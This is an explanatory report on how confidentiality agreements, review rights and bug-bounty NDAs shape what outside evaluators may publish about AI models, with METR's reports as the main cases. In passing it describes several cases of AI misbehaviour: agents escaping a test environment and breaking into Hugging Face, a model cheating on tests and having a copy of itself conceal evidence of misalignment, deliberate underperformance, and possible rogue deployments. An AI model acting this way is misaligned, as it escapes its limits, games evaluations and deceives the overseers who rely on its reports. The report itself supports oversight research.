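# Confidential contracts, secret attack methods and open publication in AI model testing

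## Who tests AI models, and what each party keeps secret

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, known as developers, build the most capable AI models and let outside organisations test them, often before public release. An outside organisation that tests a model, or reviews the developer's own evidence about its risks, is called an evaluator. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop people from misusing those abilities.

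An evaluator may work with a model the developer has not announced, find a way past its safeguards, and hold transcripts that would be useful to criminals. Some evaluators are companies that sell their services to developers, and others are nonprofits that exist to publish what they learn. This difference only partly predicts who keeps findings secret, because nonprofits also sign confidentiality agreements and companies publish some of their results. At least one well-known evaluator has left the nonprofit sector to become a company.

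### Capability evaluations, red teaming and system cards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. OpenAI arranged outside capability evaluations of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. They assessed how long the model could work on its own, whether it would deceive its overseers, and how well it could plan laboratory work and carry out offensive hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) names two of the tests. One came from METR, a research group that estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, and the other was the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

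Red teaming means deliberately attacking a model or its safeguards to find failures before someone else does. A red teamer might hide instructions in a document to see whether an AI agent that reads it follows them instead of the user's. OpenAI uses the term only for stress-testing particular safeguards and treats capability assessments as separate. The distinction matters for secrecy because red teaming mainly produces working attacks, whereas a capability assessment produces results such as a virology test score, which describes the model but doesn't help anyone grow a virus.

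Some evaluators run no tests themselves but review the developer's, so they depend heavily on what the developer shares. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, it retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the big developers had the resources to repeat that, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its method and results over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response, and recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

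The public often learns the results from a system card, the document in which a developer reports the tests and risks of a model it releases. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had a panel of experts try biological scenarios they had devised on a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful. The experts scored how much the answers would help a novice and how much they would help an expert like themselves, and OpenAI reported the exercise in both system cards. Because the developer writes the system card, readers can get the evaluator's own account only if the evaluator publishes one.

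### The evaluators

Irregular is a security company that began in 2023 as Pattern Labs Inc., according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired it to find out how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud, and to recommend ways of preventing that. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025), which advised the company on its $80 million of early funding, named the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures as the lead investors. Irregular is open about some of its work. In *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, it says that it has millions of dollars in annual revenue, works with the British government on vetting the cyber abilities of new models, and wrote a paper with the research institute RAND on how to stop thieves from stealing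 a model's weights.

Gray Swan, another company, grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University on how AI systems fail under attack. It raised $40 million from investors in May 2026. In a funding announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), the company reported more than 20 customers and counted 11 recent system cards that cite it, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The announcement also describes the Arena, an ongoing competition in which more than 15,000 people attack AI models. The competition has produced over a million records of attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train two products it sells. Shade attacks a customer's AI system automatically, and Cygnal blocks dangerous behaviour while the system runs.

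Haize Labs was until recently a third firm of this kind, but it is no longer an independent evaluator. Leonard Tang started it in 2024, and it sold red teaming, safeguards and monitoring tools. Its clients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Air Canada and Epic Games (Scott, 2026, *Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability*). On 17 September 2026 Beacon Software, a holding company in Toronto, announced that it had bought Haize. Dina (2026), in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*, reported that the team would become Beacon's applied research group and work on AI for the 45 software companies that Beacon owns.

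METR is a nonprofit that lists itself as a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. It is funded by donations, including from foundations and individuals, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but reports that it has never accepted funding from an AI company, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It uses large amounts of free model access from developers, which OpenAI and METR classify differently. OpenAI offers every outside assessor compensation that never depends on the result, and it counts free credits for using its models as a form of compensation. METR says it takes no compensation for its evaluations and mentions the free access separately.

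A tester's classification can quickly go out of date. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against the people who run them, used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that lends its legal status to a project. In January 2026, it announced that it was leaving the sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company that may have shareholders and make profits but also commits to a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It took money from investors and set up a product team to build tools that monitor AI agents. To protect its mission, it reserved two seats on a planned larger board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. It also hired a valuation firm to price the intellectual property it wanted to take with it, and paid the sponsor that price. Philanthropy still funds some of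 Apollo's research.

### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids a party to reveal specified information. Outside assessors who work with OpenAI, whatever their legal form, sign one so that the company can show them things it has not made public. METR's early work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude was "all under NDA", according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the developers what it had found, which is partly why it asked people not to describe the work as an audit.

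A commercial contract does not rule out publication. OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish, and it gives three examples of work published after such a review: METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo's report on o1, and Irregular's assessment of GPT-5. METR is a charity that refuses developers' money and Irregular is a company that earns part of its income from them, yet both published on GPT-5 after OpenAI's review. The contract's terms on publication matter at least as much as whether the evaluator is a for-profit company.

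A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024) require each side to keep the other's ordinary confidential information secret for five years, and its trade secrets for as long as the law treats them as such. Those terms cover Gray Swan's software, and a red-teaming client may sign different ones. A stock of attacks that still work seems a good candidate for a trade secret if its owner guards it, but a court would have to decide whether a given stock qualifies.

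### Four things to withhold

People who argue about secrecy in AI testing are often talking about different secrets. Their arguments involve at least four kinds of material, and who benefits from secrecy depends on the kind.

Most contracts first protect the developer's own information, such as the existence of a model, how it was trained and when it will be released. Secrecy benefits the developer, whose rivals would like to know all of this, and the evaluator, which could lose its access after a leak. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted to a small group. Facts about unreleased models are at the most restricted end. Only the researchers directly involved know them, and these researchers refer to the model by a codename and keep even the developer's identity secret from their colleagues. Confidentiality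 may also benefit the public indirectly, because developers would presumably share less with evaluators if they expected it all to become public. Under confidentiality, OpenAI has given some evaluators a model without its usual safeguards, or the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, which can reveal that the model is underperforming on purpose during a test.

If an evaluator discovers that a safeguard fails, the developer benefits from keeping the finding secret, but its customers and the public mostly do not. The developer has a legitimate reason to delay disclosure while it repairs the fault, because others could exploit it, though that reason weakens once the repair is done. A commercial evaluator may also benefit from secrecy, because clients like a discreet supplier. Clients can receive extensive material. Gray Swan's *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet* offers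 clients a summary, transcripts they can reproduce, severity ratings, a repair plan and the raw data. An outsider judging the client's product would want most of the same material.

Attack methods and test questions usually come from the evaluator. A company that sells red teaming has two reasons to keep its attacks secret: they give it a commercial advantage, and other people could misuse them. Test questions also need to stay out of the data on which developers train their models. A model trained on the questions may score well by remembering the answers, so the test is no longer a reliable measure of its ability. This problem is called contamination. The developer might welcome the higher score, but it would mislead anyone who relies on the result, so an evaluator has good reason to hide the questions even from a developer that is its client.

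Test results can also include content that could help someone cause harm. When OpenAI's experts put biological scenarios to a model that refused nothing, some of the answers may have contained usable instructions. Withholding those passages benefits everyone except would-be attackers. The usual remedy is redaction, the removal of specific information from a report before its release. Redaction can be narrow enough that readers still learn that a model gave dangerous help, and how often, without seeing the help itself.

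A red team's report on an unreleased model can contain four kinds of sensitive information: the model's name, how often its safeguards failed, how the attack works, and what the model wrote. The name can be published when the model is released, and the failure rate after the safeguards are repaired. A general description can replace the details of the attack, and the dangerous output should probably never be published. A good reason to withhold one part does not justify withholding the others, so the danger of the output is not a reason to hide the failure rate.

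### What secrecy might cost

The purpose of outside testing determines whether any of this is a problem. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) set a demanding standard in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* They call an evaluation independent if the evaluators use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. They add that evaluators need the means to run and repeat tests, and institutions stable enough to continue the work. Under their scheme, evaluators control a philanthropic grant but only partly control credits from a provider; METR depends on both. The paper applies the scheme to African evaluation projects and joint exercises by government institutes, so applying it to private evaluators in America goes beyond the cases it covers.

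The standard still helps to separate two possible harms of secrecy. Outsiders might be unable to judge how risky a model is, because they never see the finding or see only the developer's summary of it. They might also be unable to repeat the test. The second harm can occur without the first. If an evaluator publishes a clear result but withholds the test questions, readers can form a judgement but have to take the evaluator's word for the result.

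Secrecy also hurts other evaluators and developers, who cannot learn from a failure they never hear about. A developer that receives a private report can fix its own model while a rival releases one with the same weakness. Some lessons still spread under commercial secrecy. Gray Swan tells prospective clients that every engagement draws on attack strategies from its wider network, so a lesson from one system can reach the owner of another if both are customers.

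## What an evaluator's contract allows it to publish

Contracts between developers and evaluators are usually confidential, so readers of a test report rarely know what the evaluator was free to include. On 19 November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release. It described the excerpts as illustrative, and they appear to come from more than one agreement. Two use the term "Supplier" for the evaluator and mention services it performs for OpenAI. Another uses the terms "Researcher" and "Receiving Party" and has its own exceptions to confidentiality. The supplier and researcher terms can differ on whether an evaluator may publish the same finding. OpenAI did not say which evaluators had signed which terms, or whether any had signed both.

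### The clauses OpenAI published

The supplier terms define confidential information broadly. It includes the terms of the agreement and whatever the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research while doing the job. It also includes the "Supplier Work Product", which the excerpts don't define but which presumably means the evaluator's test results, transcripts and report.

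An evaluator's own results are therefore confidential as soon as it produces them. It must keep them secret and may use them only to perform services for OpenAI, unless another clause allows more. It also can't tell readers which restrictions it accepted, unless OpenAI agrees or has already made them public.

Information is not confidential if it is already public through no fault of the evaluator, if the evaluator can show that it rightfully had the information beforehand, or if the information came from someone else who was entitled to share it. The researcher terms also exempt information developed independently by evaluator staff who had no access to OpenAI's proprietary information. They allow disclosures that a law or court order requires, though the evaluator must try to limit what it reveals and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts has an exception for voluntarily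 warning a regulator, although the full agreements may have one.

The supplier terms let the evaluator use its work product for research, academic publication and education, under a right that it either kept or was licensed back by OpenAI. The mention of a licence suggests that OpenAI owns the work product under some agreements. The use must be noncommercial and must not reveal OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. The evaluator must also submit the text to OpenAI and get written approval before it publishes or discloses anything.

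These conditions seem to conflict, because if all work product is confidential, a rule against revealing confidential information would prevent the evaluator from publishing any of it. The sensible reading is probably that when OpenAI approves a text, it also permits the evaluator to reveal what the text contains. On that reading, the evaluator has a right to request publication, and OpenAI decides whether to allow it.

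The same excerpt protects "Non-Public Models", which are models that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. The outputs of these models are confidential, as is any work product the evaluator created or discovered by using them. The definition also covers versions of a model and snapshots, which are copies saved at particular moments in its development.

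Under the researcher terms, confidentiality ends two years after the information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. The terms also exempt material in a noncommercial research publication if OpenAI approved it in writing, or if it resulted from a version of OpenAI's technology that is generally available to the public.

### A flaw found 30 days before release

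Suppose an evaluator discovers on 1 March that a safeguard fails in an unreleased OpenAI model, and OpenAI releases the model on 31 March.

On 1 March, the proposed publication date, the evaluator can't publish anything about the flaw without OpenAI's written consent. The supplier terms require consent because the model is still unreleased on that date and so meets their definition of a non-public model. The researcher terms also require written approval to publish findings from a version that isn't generally available. The evaluator can tell OpenAI about the flaw, and OpenAI can repair it.

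On 31 March, the two sets of terms diverge. Under the supplier terms, the release removes one reason to treat the finding as confidential, because the model is no longer non-public, assuming the evaluator tested the version OpenAI released. But the evaluator still needs written approval to publish, because that condition applies to all its work product, not just work on unreleased models.

Under the researcher terms, the evaluator might not need approval. It could argue that the flaw, although found before the release, came from a version that is now generally available. OpenAI seems to take a stricter view. It wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a survey of developers by a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, that results from the red-teaming period are under NDA or require its prior approval.

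The version tested may matter as much as the date. OpenAI said in the survey that it had given outside assessors of o3, an earlier model, both early checkpoints (snapshots of the unfinished model) and the final launch candidates. A flaw in a launch candidate would probably be a flaw in a public model on 31 March. A flaw that appeared only in an early checkpoint might remain confidential indefinitely under the supplier terms, because OpenAI may never release that checkpoint. It is unclear from the excerpts what happens if OpenAI makes a small change to the launch candidate just before release.

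The evaluator could try to avoid the problem by repeating the test on the public model. OpenAI said in the survey that evaluators who independently test a deployed model may publish without its approval, which matches the researcher terms. This works if the flaw is still there. If OpenAI repaired it before 31 March, the new test won't detect it, and the public may never learn that the safeguard once failed. The evaluator also can't repeat a test that depended on special access, such as a version without safeguards or written reasoning that ordinary users can't see.

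The second test also raises legal doubts. The supplier terms forbid the evaluator to use confidential information for anything except its services to OpenAI, and an evaluator that goes straight to a weakness it already knows about is arguably breaking this rule. Permission to publish is also different from permission to attack the product. The Stanford HAI policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven major developers and concluded that none offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Leading companies' terms of service prohibited such research, so a tester risked losing its account or even legal action.

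As a last resort, the evaluator can wait for the two-year limit in the researcher terms to expire. It is unclear when the two years begin, because they run from disclosure and the evaluator discovered this flaw itself. OpenAI might also argue that an unrepaired weakness is a trade secret. By the time the limit expired, the finding would probably be mainly of historical interest, since OpenAI (2026) was inviting outsiders to attack GPT-5.6 less than a year after GPT-5's release. The published supplier terms have no time limit, though the full contract might.

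### What a commercial firm can reuse

A red-teaming company that brings its own attacks to a job can keep using them for other clients, because the supplier terms don't treat information it rightfully had beforehand as confidential. The company must show that it already had the attacks, so it has good reason to keep dated records of its methods before each job starts. The exception covers only the method, so if an old attack works on an unreleased OpenAI model, that result is confidential.

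The company has much less freedom with an attack it discovers during the job. Such an attack is probably work product, and if the company found it using an unreleased model, it also falls under the non-public model clause. The supplier terms forbid commercial use of confidential information outside the job, and the publication right covers only noncommercial purposes. Read literally, these terms would prevent the company from trying the attack on another developer's model for a fee or adding it to an automated testing product, even if other models probably have the same weakness.

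Many attacks are likely to fall between the two. A testing company might adapt a familiar technique until it works on a new model. It could argue that it already owned the technique and that only the particular prompts count as work product. Whether this argument succeeds would probably depend on the definition of work product, which OpenAI has not published.

This could matter a lot to Gray Swan, which shares attack strategies across its engagements. Its contracts with developers aren't public. It may have negotiated broader rights to reuse what it finds, or it may draw on attacks from its public competition, which a client's confidentiality terms wouldn't restrict in the same way.

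It is also unclear when a company's report counts as noncommercial. A technical report by a firm that sells testing is research, but it also advertises the firm. OpenAI let Irregular publish its assessment of GPT-5, but has not said whether these terms applied to Irregular.

If the developer logs a test, the evaluator reveals its methods by running it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it offers to retain no data on request where this is technically feasible, but can't always do so before a model's release. The published excerpts contain a good deal about the evaluator's obligations to OpenAI but very little about what OpenAI may do with the evaluator's attacks.

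### Terms at other developers

No comparable contract text from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI appears to be public. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question, so it had no publication terms to report. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, selected four different arrangements, ranging from company review with possible redactions to a commitment to reproduce an evaluator's independent report in full. Zhipu declined to name its evaluators, so outsiders can't check its answers. It also wrote that it "intend[ed]" to share the model with them, so the answers may describe plans rather than past practice.

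Some evaluators have obtained better terms than those in OpenAI's excerpts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangements for METR's Frontier Risk Report, which dealt partly with how developers use and monitor AI internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. The published report still leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission.

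OpenAI kept more control over an investigation in the summer of 2026, after its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the agents had behaved. Charnock and colleagues explain that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the resulting report, except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators described the significance of the redactions.

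OpenAI has therefore agreed to at least three arrangements: approval of the evaluator's text, a broad right to redact, and publication without approval. This suggests evaluators can negotiate, at least if a developer wants their help enough. It also means the terms in the 2025 excerpts may not have applied to every report on an OpenAI model.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say on what goes into its system cards, including excerpts from evaluators' reports. It shows evaluators any summary of their work that it plans to publish, but they cannot require changes.

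The industry's general guidance does little to fill the gaps. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes approaches that the Forum's members use or have considered. Assessors are expected to maintain confidentiality agreements and to show that they can handle sensitive information before they receive it. Developers provide only the minimum information necessary and protect intellectual property such as training data and model weights. The Forum also accepts that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test exactly if it relies on a company's secret techniques or on infrastructure that the company can't safely share.

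The Forum wants assessments to include clear documentation and comprehensive reporting of results. But it gives assessors no right to publish those results and doesn't specify who should receive them. It says protocols for sharing findings while protecting commercially sensitive information still need to be developed. An evaluator could meet the Forum's standard of independent judgement and still be unable to share its conclusions with anyone except its client.

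OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators explain in their reports what claim they tested, which version and safeguards they used, how much effort they allowed, and how they checked for misleading results. This advice is subject to security and confidentiality concerns, so an evaluator can follow it only as far as its contract permits.

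### Confidentiality in bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounties for universal jailbreaks, meaning single techniques that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful questions. These programmes focus on biological threats, accept only selected applicants and require them to sign an NDA.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need Anthropic's express permission to reveal the test questions, the details of the safeguards, the identity of other participants or any jailbreak they find, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may use, share and publish their submissions indefinitely, without further obligation to them.

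OpenAI's terms are similarly broad. Its *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) placed all prompts, model responses, findings and communications under an NDA, and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used the same wording. In July 2026 OpenAI turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the main reward to $50,000. Neither company's public summary gives a date after which participants may speak freely, though the NDAs may include one.

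Bounty terms can be stricter than the terms for testing before release. Testing in the GPT-5 bounty began on 16 September 2025, after the model's release. Participants could not publish a flaw they found without OpenAI's approval, although an independent evaluator who found the same flaw in the public model could have, according to the company's survey answers.

The danger of the subject matter justifies much of this secrecy, and participants accept the restrictions in return for a possible reward. A permanent ban on general statements about repaired flaws, such as roughly how long it took to defeat a safeguard, is harder to justify.

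### Review, approval and the risk of a veto

OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' publications to protect confidential information and to make sure that the facts are right. Both reasons are reasonable, because an evaluator might not realise that a detail reveals an unreleased product, or might misunderstand the system it tested.

OpenAI doesn't need a right of approval to correct mistakes or remove secrets. It could do both with a right to see the text beforehand and a limited right to redact it. A right of approval also lets the company stop a report because it dislikes the findings. The published clause sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and doesn't limit its grounds for refusal, so on paper the company can veto the report.

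A research contract can protect a company's secrets without letting the company control the conclusions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reproduces the publication clause of an agreement between a company and a university researcher. The researcher must send the company a draft at least 30 days before publication. In that time the company can require the deletion of its confidential information, and it can delay publication for up to another 30 days if it needs to file a patent application. Otherwise the researcher is free to publish. The company must also let the researcher disclose enough about the data to report the results completely and accurately. A contract for testing an unreleased AI model might need a stronger security exception, because the model may be more dangerous than hiring data.

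OpenAI can reply that its reviews have not kept embarrassing results from the public. Its playbook cites Apollo's evaluation of GPT-5.5, which found signs in 52% of samples from one test that the model recognised its alignment was being evaluated. This makes the result that GPT-5.5 did not deliberately underperform less reassuring. The playbook also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. These examples make it unlikely that OpenAI routinely blocks unfavourable results, although a government institute may have different terms from a private evaluator.

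The public can't tell how often OpenAI has refused approval or asked for a finding to be softened, because it sees only the reports that appeared. An evaluator would have difficulty complaining about a refusal, because the supplier terms make both its findings and the terms of the agreement confidential. METR has described how review worked in practice, but its experience may not be typical.

A veto can also affect a report without being used. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily and have considerable power over the terms, while evaluators need good relations with them to get access to future models. An evaluator may therefore feel pressure to avoid a finding or disclosure that could end its access. Removing the approval clause wouldn't eliminate this pressure, since the developer could still decline to work with the evaluator again,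 but an evaluator willing to take that risk could publish. Charnock and colleagues want developers to give up the power to block findings, but they acknowledge that more developers might let evaluators in if they could keep that power.

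## How nonprofit evaluators publish under confidentiality agreements

METR is the easiest nonprofit evaluator to study because it often reports what kind of agreement it worked under, whether the developer approved the text and what the developer removed. Its terms have changed a lot since 2023. When it tested GPT-4 and Claude that year, it had no right to disclose its findings. It also had too little access for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected the results to affect the developers' release decisions, as METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

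METR can do some of its work without a confidentiality agreement. By September 2026 it had listed 15 evaluation reports on particular models, 12 in partnership with developers and three with no company involvement. Those three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. An evaluator that tests a public model without the developer's help can publish what it likes, but it can't see unreleased models, the developer's internal incident reports or the details of how the developer trained the model. METR accepts confidentiality to see some of those things.

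| METR's work | Access | Developer's power over the text | Redactions | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 report, August 2025 | The model, its reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve it | Details of the questionnaire, longer extracts of reasoning, context on an interim report | OpenAI approved the text; the redactions didn't affect the conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, October 2025 | Anthropic's full report, internal documents, staff interviews | Anthropic chose the cuts to its own report | Small technical passages, each marked | Whether the cuts were reasonable, and which ones mattered |
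| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | The best internal models of four companies, and private information about their use | No approval of the final text; each company approved the release of its own non-public facts | Some supporting detail, mostly unmarked | Nothing else important to the conclusions was missing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol note, June 2026 | Two versions of the model, its reasoning, updated questionnaire answers | OpenAI had to approve it | None that changed conclusions or tone | OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions |
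| Assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | 11 weeks with internal data and staff | METR could publish its main conclusions; Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | The conclusions depended on redacted evidence |

### Reports that OpenAI approved

METR opened its GPT-5 report, published on 7 August 2025, with a note on independence. It said that it had worked under a standard NDA, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. It added that no other report on its website had needed such approval, which would include its earlier reports on OpenAI models such as GPT-4.5 and o3.

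METR seems to have accepted the stricter terms in exchange for more information. OpenAI answered a new "assurance checklist", a set of questions about the assumptions behind METR's assessment. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), that review helped METR decide that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading.

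Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed further details and specific wording about the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public report that METR didn't intend as formal oversight.

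The first two items on Sato's list come from the two sources of evidence that METR had singled out as advances. Readers could learn that the checklist and the reasoning had reassured METR, but they couldn't examine either in full. With the list, they can at least see where the argument is incomplete, without learning anything OpenAI wanted to protect. Any evaluator could publish a list like this if its contract lets it describe the categories of material it removed.

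The arrangement METR had presented as an exception soon became its normal one with OpenAI. METR put the same note on its report about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November 2025 and on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR was more explicit in the Sol note about what approval meant. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look for confidential information and intellectual property and would not alter METR's conclusions about risk. METR reports that the review led to no changes in its conclusions, takeaways or tone, and to no other changes it considered a problem. METR could also publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI could legally have stopped it from sharing conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation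 as robust formal oversight.

OpenAI's right could have covered a large part of the report. METR considered its measurements of Sol unreliable because the model had cheated so often in the tests. It relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also judged, based partly on internal incidents that OpenAI had disclosed to it, that OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous behaviour. How much METR could have published over OpenAI's objection depends on how much of this information OpenAI had made public itself.

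OpenAI did approve some unflattering findings. METR wrote that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup, and that in some of the incidents the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. But all three reports that OpenAI approved had reassuring overall conclusions, so METR's experience so far is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a report that found one of its models too dangerous to release.

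### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also tested Anthropic's models, but some of its most detailed work on them has been reviewing Anthropic's own risk reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

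Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted versions of the report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from tests of the model's alignment, and the evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 fell below one of its danger thresholds. METR interviewed key employees and sent follow-up questions, including one about whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. METR published the questions from its assurance checklist but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

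Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR says it considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed and how much, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts reasonably balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. The cuts were fairly small and concerned how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic had marked where it made each cut, and METR agreed that the missing details could have helped competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models.

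METR also thought readers needed to know how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. In response, Anthropic added some details about the difference between the two Opus models and disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in training methods. Anthropic kept the estimate itself secret, which METR considered appropriate, but METR identified the redactions on this subject as the only ones that mattered to its assessment of the report's claims.

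This procedure tells readers more than a redaction alone would, because someone outside the company has read the missing material and said whether it matters. Readers still don't know what the material is, and they have to trust the judgement of a reviewer who, in this case, was chosen by Anthropic.

Some of METR's criticism of Anthropic's report never reached the public. An earlier draft of METR's review raised 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version raised nine minor and three significant ones. METR explained that Anthropic had addressed many of its objections by changing the report, and that some of the remaining issues were new. The changes presumably improved the report, as review is supposed to, but the public couldn't see how good Anthropic's reasoning had been before METR corrected it.

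METR (2026) handled revisions differently when it reviewed Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. It again read the unredacted original and applied the same four criteria. Anthropic sent it one version dated 11 February and a revised one on 3 March, and METR published a review of each, with an appendix explaining the differences. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the later version, and promised another review if the public text contained changes that affected METR's opinions. This guards against a developer getting an endorsement for one text and publishing another.

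The May 2026 review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR concluded that the evidence in the report didn't adequately support this argument. The survey's sample was small, its questions were too coarse, and its framing was poor. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". More fundamentally, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of it.

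METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. METR reviewed both the original text and Anthropic's planned corrections and recommended that people read its review of the original, so this time readers could still see the report's faults.

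So a nonprofit that depends on a developer for access can say publicly that the developer's argument is weak. Criticism was easier in this case because METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk, and much of what it criticized was evidence Anthropic had already published. Access may still have helped, since an outsider who saw only a summary of the survey would have struggled to notice the miscounted response.

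In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR says it found no specific redactions to assess. It did have non-public evidence, some of it from its previous review, for which Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions and shared five passages cut from the public report on Opus 4.6. Marking redactions alerts readers only to material that a company wrote into a document and then removed, not to material it left out from the start.

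### The first Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR tried to assess several companies at once, on a schedule independent of their model releases. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

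METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how METR published findings based on confidential company information. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of AI development. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and could have facts removed or made anonymous. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits for accuracy or to add information, but the companies had no right to approve the text.

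Until a company approved the release of any non-public information, it could also leave the project for any reason, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Because the private reports came before that approval, a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it and then withdraw without being named. Readers therefore can't tell whether any companies started the project besides the four that finished.

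Letting companies withdraw without public notice may well have helped METR recruit them for an exercise that none of them had tried before. But the companies with the worst private reports would have the most reason to leave, so the ones that remain could make the industry look safer than it is. METR could have reduced this problem without naming anyone by publishing the number that withdrew, although with so few leading developers, readers might have guessed which ones.

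The report begins by stating that, except where the text notes otherwise, no company had redacted information that was important to METR's conclusions. METR decided what was important and acknowledges that this was subjective. The report leaves out some interesting details that supported its main claims, and it doesn't mark where. Marking every gap would have been harder than in the reviews of Anthropic's reports, because METR wrote the public text after the companies had chosen what to release. But without those marks, readers can't tell which claims METR could have supported better.

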